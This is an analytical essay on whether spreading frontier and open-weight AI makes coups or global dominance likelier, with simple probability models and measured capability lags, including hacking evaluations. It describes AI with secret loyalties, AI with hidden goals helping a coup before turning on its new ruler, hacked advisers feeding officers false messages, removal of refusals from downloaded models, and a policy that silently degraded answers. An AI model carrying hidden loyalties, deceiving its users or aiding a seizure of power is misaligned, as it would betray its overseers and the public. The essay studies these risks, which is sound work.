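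Leaks give followers results they would otherwise have to discover themselves. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) points out that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made it much easier to build similar systems, even though the company revealed little more than a graph. Spies and hackers might get much more. But a theft yields only the leader's work up to that day. If the leader's methods became six times more efficient each month, a follower that took two months to put stolen methods to use would start with methods 36 times less efficient than the leader's newest. To avoid falling further behind, it would have to steal repeatedly or learn enough from the theft to speed up its own research.

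The leader might also pause all its research. If it is four months ahead and the follower keeps its usual pace, a two-month pause cuts the lead to two months and a four-month pause eliminates it. Delaying a product release is different, because the developer can keep using and improving the model internally. Outsiders would see rivals catch up with the developer's released models while its real lead stayed the same or grew.

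The Next Web reports that Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. The company wants a mechanism that would let several laboratories in different countries slow down together and verify that the others had slowed. Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose pausing alone, but its argument is sound, though incomplete. The main beneficiary of a lone pause would probably be another frontier developer, which might be no safer as the leader. But smaller actors would gain some time to prepare for the capabilities the old leader already had, and they would be less far behind if the new leader was slower than the old one.

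Opposition can slow leading AI developers that don't want to pause. In the United States, local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Developers in countries with fewer obstacles could use the delay to catch up if they could get the chips.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A lead in AI research gives its holder better software, which the holder would have to turn into economic or military power to dominate other countries. Forethought examines how a country might outgrow the rest of the world economically without attacking anyone. When AI and robots can do most work, a country can invest its output in more AI and robots, which act as additional workers and produce more output to invest, so growth speeds up. Among countries growing this way, the largest grows fastest, so its lead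 over the others widens.

Forethought models a country's output as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and k is a constant, so a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. Suppose two trading blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and initially grow at 30% and 20% a year. The larger bloc's share rises to 69% after two years, 86% after three and 98% after 3.3. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

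Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought finds this plausible, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and the United States and its allies together already have more than half. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be costly. But if growth had become very fast, a government might accept a temporary loss in return for lasting dominance.

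Forethought is most convinced by the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting technologies that others had already developed. The same could happen with advanced AI, even if the leader shared nothing on purpose. Most factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but engineers there could then take the robots apart and copy them. The US government could ban such sales, but the companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

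Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. An alliance might do this against authoritarian rivals by extending export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also do it, using obedient AI to run the government and block trades that would help others. Seizing power in one country could therefore remove one of the main obstacles to global dominance.

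### What a decisive lead would require

For a lead of a few months to become decisive in this way, r would have to stay above 1 through many doublings on hardware the leader already had or could quickly get. The gains would have to extend well beyond software and mathematics. Other developers would have to be unable to automate their own research, steal the results or buy the leader's services in time. Governments would have to let it happen, or the leader would have to control one. Each condition is possible, but all of them must hold at once, and the evidence from 2026 does not yet establish even the first.

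The leader would also need time to build things. Forethought considers a company with a temporary monopoly on advanced AI, and generously assumes that the company first acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and then has nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world, the company would have to double its stock every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that just after AI can do all human work, the stock would take about a year to double, which would leave the company with about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later added that the AI available after an intelligence explosion would be a better basis for the estimate and would make sufficiently fast growth more plausible.

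The calculation leaves out military force. A leader able to disable other countries' weapons or computer networks might not need to outproduce them. A lead of months could then be enough, even without a robot industry that doubles every few weeks. The conditions on research and copying would still apply to a leader seeking global dominance this way, but not to a faction seizing power in one country.

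## Whether more capable actors make a seizure of power likelier

To take over a country, a faction needs an advantage only over its opponents at home. The spread of AI capability gives more factions the means to gain that advantage, but it can also give their opponents better defences. Counting the capable actors is therefore not enough to tell whether seizures of power become more likely.

### The danger of exclusive access

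People who expect diffusion to dilute the risk worry that one group will have AI nobody else can match. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, lists this exclusive access as one of three risk factors. The other two are singular loyalty, where AI openly follows one leader, and secret loyalty, where the AI's allegiance is hidden from the institution that uses it. All three depend on AI much more advanced than that of 2025, able to outperform the best human experts at hacking, strategic planning and weapons development.

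Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. If only a chief executive and a few colleagues could use these systems, they would have more expert help than the legislature, the courts and the army combined. A second developer with comparable AI would reduce that advantage. Its systems could find flaws in the army's software before plotters exploited them, or examine the first developer's models for hidden loyalties.

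Exclusive access also makes the other two risks worse. A president with the only first-rate AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems into the army, and a chief executive could hide loyalties in AI systems that no outsider had the skill to detect. Ending a monopoly on the best AI would therefore help reduce all three risks.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a race between countries. It warns that if the United States won a race to build AI far more capable than people, the few Americans in control of it would have a decisive advantage over all other Americans, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. On this argument, a monopoly on the most capable AI increases the danger both to the world and to the country that holds it, and rivals with comparable AI would reduce both dangers.

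Forethought's remedy is to share access to AI, but with different people for different capabilities. It would give strategic advice to almost everyone, including all political parties. Hacking capabilities would go first to those who protect critical systems, and AI research capabilities to a developer's staff and auditors. It would not share military capabilities widely, but several government bodies would oversee them.

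Sharing access to a model is very different from publishing its weights. Many of Forethought's safeguards depend on the provider controlling the model, and publishing the weights ends that control. A colonel with a downloaded copy could train it to stop refusing his requests, and nobody else would see how he used it. Someone could therefore consistently accept Forethought's argument for sharing and oppose publishing the most capable models.

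Having several providers also helps only if they are independent. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army can choose among several AI advisers, but most officers use the same one because it is the best. Plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Forethought also warns that if several manufacturers design their drones with AI from one developer, that developer could subvert them all. A country whose ministries buy from six local firms would have the same problem if all six had adapted the same downloaded model.

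### The case for open weights

In July 2026, amid talk of an American ban on Chinese models, technology companies made a broader case for diffusion in an open letter, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral and Palantir. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has a longer list that includes Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

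The signatories argue that downloadable models create competition among developers, chip makers and application companies, which keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. They acknowledge that modified versions of published models are hard to trace or reverse.

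Many of the signatories would profit from what they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and companies such as Perplexity and Replit build products on models and want those models to be cheap. But OpenAI and Google, which sell access to closed models, signed too. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, published its own position three days after the letter. According to Willison, it said it had never advocated banning open weights, but it called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and warned of authoritarian governments getting ahead of the United States.

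The letter is mostly about market concentration. If a hospital can switch AI suppliers, none of them can charge whatever it likes. A president who wants to cancel an election could also choose among suppliers, and competition would lower his costs. The think tank CSET had earlier listed both effects in an overview of open models: less concentration of power in the AI industry, but also easier access for hostile states and malicious groups. The letter gives good reasons to expect the first effect, but no evidence about how many governments would misuse the models.

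### How few people a coup needs

The argument for multiplication is that AI reduces the number of people needed to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a small group with highly advanced AI could carry out a coup, which traditionally needs many conspirators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a loyal automated army and police force would let dictators do without the coalition of supporters they need today.

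*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that security forces can restrain a government by standing aside while others overthrow it. Automation weakens this check too. The software only has to be good enough to replace the officers who might have turned against the ruler, so it does not have to be the best in the world.

The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse or talk. Suppose each person the plotters approach is 95% likely to cooperate and keep the secret. If the plot needs 50 people, the chance that nobody refuses or talks is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If it needs only 10, the chance is 60%, and with five it is 77%. These figures are only illustrative, because real conspirators choose people they trust and influence one another, but needing 10 people instead of 50 would help a plot far more than modestly better plans.

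Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own, made this argument more immediate in spring 2026. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to selected companies, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their systems first. A few plotters with such a model might cut off a parliament's communications or a city's electricity at a decisive moment, a task that once needed a large team of specialists. When other developers reach the same level, and later when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, the number of people needed to cause such disruption will fall in many countries at once. Testing would be needed to show how much an older model could still do against defences built with newer ones.

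Disruption alone does not give anyone control of a country. Someone still has to arrest the ministers, occupy the broadcaster and issue orders that others obey. Until machines can do this work, five hackers need allies with guns, so a coup needs many more people than a cyberattack. But Forethought notes that coups often succeed by making success look inevitable, so false messages to the right officers might persuade many of them not to resist. In that case the plotters would need far fewer soldiers of their own.

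In an objection from legal theory, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because autonomous systems can behave unpredictably and break the law, and because a regime that replaces workers with machines creates many disaffected citizens. It adds that simulated loyalty cannot replace loyalty to a nation or a party. Unpredictability would be a serious problem for a ruler whose drones might ignore his orders, though Forethought thinks that even AI with hidden goals of its own could help carry out a coup before turning on the new ruler. The point about simulated loyalty matters less, because a drone that reliably obeys orders is useful to a dictator even if it has no real loyalty to him.

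### Many actors and a dangerous few

The philosopher Bostrom gave a more general reason to worry about large numbers of capable actors. His vulnerable world hypothesis, quoted in full in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent their citizens from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have very different motives. He gives the example of "easy nukes", a technology so destructive and so simple that a few people willing to use it could devastate civilisation. He calls those people the "apocalyptic residual", which *Civilizational vulnerabilities* defines as actors who would destroy civilisation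 even at great loss to themselves.

Coups are only partly comparable to mass destruction. Far more people want power than want to destroy civilisation, so diffusion would reach more people with a motive. But destroying a city takes one success, while a new ruler has to keep power every day against rivals and a population that may stop cooperating. A technology can therefore be easy enough to use that it makes destruction likely without making seizures of power likely.

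The unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning people share a goal and each can take a risky action without the others' consent. Each estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one is too optimistic and acts, even if most correctly judge that they should hold back. If ten developers have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own safe to publish, there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes a model that anyone can then download.

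The unilateralist's curse describes the release of model weights much better than it describes coups. Someone trying to seize power usually acts for his own benefit and knows that others would object, so pooling everyone's judgement would not change his mind. Unlike someone publishing weights, he also can't succeed just by deciding to act, because soldiers, judges and citizens may stop him.

### The arithmetic of many small risks

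If n actors each have a chance p of seizing power in a given year, and what happens to one does not affect the others, the chance of at least one seizure is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table compares a world in which one actor has capable AI with three in which 20 have it. The numbers are invented.

| Capable actors | Chance for each, per year | At least one seizure in a year | At least one in ten years |
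|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% |

In the second row, each actor is only a quarter as likely to succeed as the single actor in the first, but the total risk is almost five times as high. The total falls below the original 2% only if each actor's chance is less than about a twentieth of the single actor's. In general, the total rises unless the individual chance falls faster than the number of actors grows.

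The table understates the risk from diffusion in one respect, because the original actor is still there when others catch up with its old models. If the leader's chance of seizing power stays at 2% and 20 others each add 0.05%, the total is 3%. The leader's chance would have to fall by about half to bring the total back to 2%. Supporters of the dilution argument therefore need to show that rivals with models a few months old would restrain the leader, not merely that each newcomer is unlikely to succeed.

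Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, over three a year, though they have become less common in recent decades. Even the second row's average of one seizure in ten years is low by comparison. But if AI freed rulers from relying on the generals and officials who could later overthrow them, the number of countries under rulers who had seized power would grow. Suppose the 20 actors with a yearly chance of 0.5% each control different countries. If a new ruler lasts ten years on average, about one of the 20 countries is under such rule at any time. If no ruler ever falls, the expected number after 50 years is more than four. A small increase in the number of coups could therefore matter less than how long their leaders stay in power.

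### When one seizure affects the next

The formula treats the actors as independent, but they would almost certainly influence one another. Suppose other governments, or opponents at home, used their own AI to stop nine of every ten attempts that would otherwise succeed. A 0.5% chance of a successful seizure would then fall to 0.05%, and the total risk would drop from the second row of the table to the last. This is the best case for diffusion, because each new actor also helps stop the others from seizing power.

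Foreign governments might not want to guard against a coup. They have often dealt with whoever controlled a country, and some would gain from the coup. *AI-enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a company or government helping a small local group take power in return for minerals or political support. The post cites the United Fruit Company, whose holdings in Guatemala contributed to a seizure of power there. It also says that a model that refuses to help a coup in Washington might still help one abroad, because its developer follows the laws and politics of its own country. If so, a faction in a poor country might get frontier AI from a patron without waiting for a downloadable version. If more foreign powers had capable AI, there would then be more possible patrons for coups as well as more possible guards against them.

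A successful seizure might also encourage others to try. Suppose that after one of the 20 actors seizes power, the others learn how it was done, and each one's yearly chance of seizing power rises from 0.5% to 2%. The chance of another seizure in the following year is then 32% instead of 9%. Published weights would make imitation easier, since the imitators could use the same model as the first actor.

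Suppose instead that all 20 countries run one supplier's model, and there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone uses a hidden flaw in it to take over them all. The chance of at least one seizure in a year is then 0.5%, far below the 9.5% for independent actors, but the average number of seizures per year is the same because all 20 countries would fall at once. One person might then control all 20, which is the danger of global dominance that spreading the models was supposed to reduce.

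Many businesses already rely on the same few AI suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through APIs, and warns that one failure could affect many customers at once. Downloadable models could reduce that dependence if different countries chose different ones, but if everyone chose the best free model, they would all depend on that model instead.

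Having more capable actors also makes cooperation harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that as systems able to help with AI research spread, more actors can work at the frontier, which makes a coordinated pause harder. The same is probably true of agreements on military AI. Two governments might agree to let no single person command all their armed drones, and to inspect each other's systems. Among 20 governments, at least one is more likely to refuse, which gives the others a reason not to sign.

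### Weighing local against global outcomes

Even if diffusion increases the number of coups, it could still be better for the world if it makes global dominance much less likely. Suppose a single country leads in AI and has a 2% yearly chance of a seizure of power, and one in four such seizures leads to control of the whole world. The yearly risk of global dominance is then 0.5%. Now suppose instead that 20 roughly equal countries each have a 0.5% yearly chance of a seizure, and only one in a hundred seizures leads to global dominance. The yearly chance of at least one local seizure rises to 9.5%, but the risk of global dominance falls to about 0.1%.

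One way to compare these worlds is by how many people would lose political power each year, on average. With a global population of eight billion, that number is at least 40 million in the first world. In the second, if each country has ten million people, local seizures account for one million and global dominance for another eight million. By this measure the second world is much safer, even though it would have far more coups.

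The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that one seizure in a hundred, instead of one in four, leads to global dominance. Nobody has measured either figure. If the leader keeps pulling away, the second scenario never happens, and coups in the 20 countries add to the original danger. A participant in *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that a takeover ends the AI race within a country but not necessarily the race between countries. Whoever seized the leading country would still face foreign rivals, and how much those rivals could do would depend on the gap in capability.

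The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Citizens of a small country with weak courts could become much less safe while everyone else became slightly safer. They would have no reason to accept this trade, and would usually have no say in whether a company abroad publishes the model.

### Who inside the country gets the model

So far each country has counted as one actor, but the effect of diffusion depends on who inside it can use the new capability. If p is the chance that an attempted seizure succeeds, A the strength of those who attempt it and D the strength of those who resist, a simple way to write this is

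p = A / (A + D).

Suppose a ruler starts with a strength of 1, and the courts, press, opposition and independent officials have a combined strength of 9. His chance of seizing power is then 10%. The table shows how that chance changes when AI multiplies the strength of one side or both.

| Who gains from AI | Ruler's strength | Opponents' strength | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 9 | 10% |
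| Ruler only, tenfold | 10 | 9 | 53% |
| Ruler tenfold, opponents threefold | 10 | 27 | 27% |
| Both tenfold | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Opponents only, tenfold | 1 | 90 | 1% |

If the rulers of 20 similar countries all get the same model, power stays as evenly spread between the countries as before. But each ruler's chance of prevailing against his own opponents may have risen from 10% to 53%. Power can therefore become more concentrated within countries even as it is diluted between them. A government could truthfully say that downloadable AI had made it less dependent on American companies, while also using that AI to rule without relying on its citizens.

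Newspapers and opposition parties can use published weights too, which favours the lower rows. Lawyers could use a model to contest hundreds of politically motivated prosecutions, and journalists could search government contracts for signs that someone was assembling a private armed force. But the ruler will usually gain more, because he already controls the police, the cameras and the budget for computers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* makes a similar point about voters and governments. Each can limit the other, voters by threatening to remove the government and the government by restricting what voters may say, but those in power may be better placed to use AI for their own ends.

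Much of this advantage could be legal. Forethought points out that governments often have powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI labour would let a president use existing laws to audit every opposition donor. The donors' lawyers might have equally good AI, but it would help them only if an independent judge still decided their cases. AI would also strengthen the courts much less if the president could ignore their rulings.

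A government that gets most of its income from taxing AI companies also has less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is true of some oil-rich governments today. This danger is greatest in the countries where the AI companies are based. A small state that runs a foreign model may earn less from it, so its ruler could still need taxpayers even once he needed fewer soldiers.

The opponents in the table are not always defenders of democracy. Where an elected government is weak, the attacker may be a militia or a group of officers, in which case the government is the defender and moves to the other side of the fraction. Giving every faction the same model would help some groups protect the constitution and others overthrow it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on whether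 people can hold those with power to account and contest their decisions. The table supports this only up to a point, because good institutions increase D but a large enough advantage in A can overcome them.

### The power of gatekeepers

Restricting AI to limit any dangers of diffusion means that someone has to decide who gets access. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski argues that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. He calls the result a "permissioned frontier". He cites an Anthropic policy that could make some of its model's answers worse, without telling the user, when someone seemed to be using the model to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to the company's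 assumption that it had the right to decide.

The limited release of Mythos raised a harder version of the same problem. Giving defenders a head start probably made many people safer, and publishing the model on the first day would have helped attackers too. But one company decided which banks and technology firms could prepare and which had to wait, using criteria that no government had set. A group planning a coup would also have had good reason to infiltrate or threaten that company.

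State restrictions can create an even stronger gatekeeper. Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would require much greater capacity for preventive policing and global governance. A world government able to stop every dangerous use of AI would also be extremely valuable to anyone who captured it. Forethought finds a similar problem in proposals for a single national AI project. Such a project could reduce racing and better protect its models from theft, but outsiders could not check it for secret loyalties, and the army would depend on one supplier.

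Forethought considers access by one actor the worst case for coups and public access to dangerous capabilities the worst for misuse, so it prefers access for a limited number of trusted institutions that watch one another. Even a total ban on using a capability is risky if the safeguards are weak, because one person who gets around them would have a monopoly. Choosing the trusted institutions is difficult. In a working democracy, they could include auditors and members of every large party. Where the president appoints the auditors and has jailed the opposition, the same selection rule would give him the model and exclude his opponents.

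Konwinski's support for openness also has limits. He proposes a public research commons, in which universities, companies and governments would give independent scientists enough computing power to work near the frontier. He accepts that its budget could not match those of the largest private developers. The commons would provide the public with experts who do not work for the companies they examine, which would help against secret loyalties. It would do less to help a court in a small country check an interior ministry that has bought a data centre.

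A foreign company that controls access to a model could protect that court or threaten it. A junta that rents Claude could lose access the day after a coup if Anthropic closed its account, while one that runs Kimi on its own servers could keep using it for as long as the servers worked. But a company that can cut off a junta can also cut off an elected government, and the people who depend on that government have no vote in the company.

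## Measured lags between frontier models and those anyone can download

How long a gatekeeper can restrict a capability depends on how soon someone else publishes a model that has it. Researchers' estimates of that delay for 2026 range from under two months to about ten months. The estimates differ mostly because researchers use different tests, different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another, and different start and end dates for measuring the delay.

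### Starting and stopping the clock

The simplest method uses score thresholds. A researcher picks a test, sets thresholds on it, for example every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each threshold and the first open-weight model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, passed several such thresholds on various tests. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same thresholds on January 20, 2025, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

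SemiAnalysis also measured how long R1 took to catch up with OpenAI's model and got a lag about twice as long, 8.5 months. It gave each model a composite score over several tests typical of the period. R1 started 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025. The two results are compatible, because R1 could do some of what OpenAI's model could in January but didn't match it overall until May.

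Both figures measure how long ago the frontier was at the open models' present level. Someone preparing for a new capability would rather know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier, but nobody can measure that until it has happened. If an analyst sorts completed lags by the closed model's release date, the most recent dates will include only the capabilities that open models matched quickly, because the others have not been matched yet. Recent lags will then look too short. Sorting by the open model's release date avoids this problem.

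Epoch AI measures the lag every day. It finds the best open-weight model available that day, then the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly better. If a new open-weight model came out every two months, each three months behind the frontier, the lag would grow from three months to five between releases and average four. A daily average is therefore longer than the release-day lag that most announcements and news reports give.

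Test scores are also uncertain, so the researcher has to decide when to count two models as level. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under this lenient rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

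### Lags in general capability

In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on its capability index was about 7 points. At one time there was no lag, because the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

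The newer analysis found a four-month lag and a capability gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI describes the lag as slightly larger than before, though the two lag estimates are not evidence of a trend. Four months is well within the interval from the earlier analysis, and the method also changed. The first analysis averaged over levels of capability, while the second averaged over days.

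Open-weight models reach score thresholds later than frontier models, and the lag is longer when the test questions are secret. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 threshold crossings, open-weight models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The comparison includes models as recent as DeepSeek V4, from April 2026. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The public and private sets share no benchmarks, so it is less likely that a few odd tests produced the pattern. However, many of the scores from 2023 and 2024 came from the developers themselves, few benchmarks covered every important model, and the analysts relied largely on Claude Opus 4.7 to judge which crossings to count.

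The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, and places it level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released that model in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2 came out. To compare models that had not all taken the same tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It assumes that a model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

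p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

and it finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On CAISI's published scale, 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time.

SemiAnalysis compared the same two models using different tests and found that GLM-5.2 had passed GPT-5.2 after six months, which makes this one of the better supported estimates. CAISI had measured a longer lag that spring, with DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

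Comparisons between countries give similar results, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The lag was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The average is higher than Epoch AI's figure for open-weight models partly because it leaves out American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1. Epoch AI also treated two models as equal only if they were within one index point, a narrower tolerance than the statistical one it used for open-weight models.

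The measured lag of Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026, depends heavily on the index used. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), puts the model 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, for which scaling01 calculated a preliminary score. The 4.4-month figure counts from GPT-5.4 Pro, the next model above Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, and the 5.3-month figure counts from GPT-5.3-Codex, the next one below. Trend lines through several years of releases gave a lag of 6.1 months.

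The blogger prefers Epoch AI's index because it accounts for the difficulty of each test, while tests of agents and short programming tasks make up 58% of the other index. Moonshot's choice of benchmarks also favoured its model, Kimi K3. Of the 35 benchmarks it published, 24 measured vision or work as an agent, and none measured serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

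Epoch AI found a similar lag on a test of everyday visual reasoning, in which it showed models 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture and asked about the assembly. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The same list of studies includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

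### Lags in hacking

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen were within reach of a technically minded novice, and eight normally required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

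The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

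The longer lag on longer tasks matters for anyone trying to concentrate power, because disabling a ministry's network is more like the simulated attack than a single puzzle. AISI considers this evidence weaker, though, because it had far fewer simulations than separate tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular skill or because it lost track of a long plan. If it lost track, software that helps a model follow its plan might shorten the lag.

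AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. In separate tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, which was released just over four months earlier. This supports the lower end of AISI's newer range.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows the size of the capability gap but gives no lag in months. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test, the models tried to build attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The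 best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven. An attacker who can try many weakly defended networks may need only one success, though the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the scenarios in one of the company's long tests. Closed models solved some in early 2026 and Kimi K3 did so that summer, but the best closed models remained more reliable over long operations.

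Z.ai announced the next leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. At building attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two. By those figures, it had almost no lag. In October, Epoch AI ranked it first among open-weight models on its index of hacking ability, but the best closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

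### Why the readings differ

Public tests probably make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers can train on the published questions, by accident or on purpose, or on tasks that closely resemble them. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, which would put it at most two months behind. On a programming benchmark that CAISI wrote but never published, GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old.

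The table sets that private benchmark beside a well-known public one. Both sets of scores come from CAISI.

| Model | Public programming test (SWE-bench Verified) | Private programming test (PortBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 90% | 80% |

GLM-5.2 is 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Training on familiar questions could explain much of the difference between these gaps, but the tests also measure different work. Models repair existing programs in the public test and rewrite whole tools in another programming language in the private one. Opus 4.8 also scores much lower on the private test than on the public one. A test that has become too easy can hide a gap altogether. On one set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 99% and GPT-5.5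 scored 100%.

Some errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are. METR, Epoch AI and others do not want to send secret test questions to a Chinese company's servers, so they rent open-weight models from outside hosts, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the original. This could account for some of the extra lag on private tests. CAISI avoided the problem by downloading GLM-5.2, running it on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published results. Closed models may also have had an advantage on certain private tests, because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. When testers try more closed models than open ones, there is also a greater chance that a closed model will reach a given score early by luck.

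The results also depend on which version of the leading model is tested. In their joint test, AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full capability, but ordinary customers get versions that block many hacking requests. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused to build a working attack from a known flaw, and people who run the model themselves can remove its refusals. For an attacker without special access, the downloadable model may therefore trail the alternatives they can use by less than these lags, and may sometimes be ahead of them.

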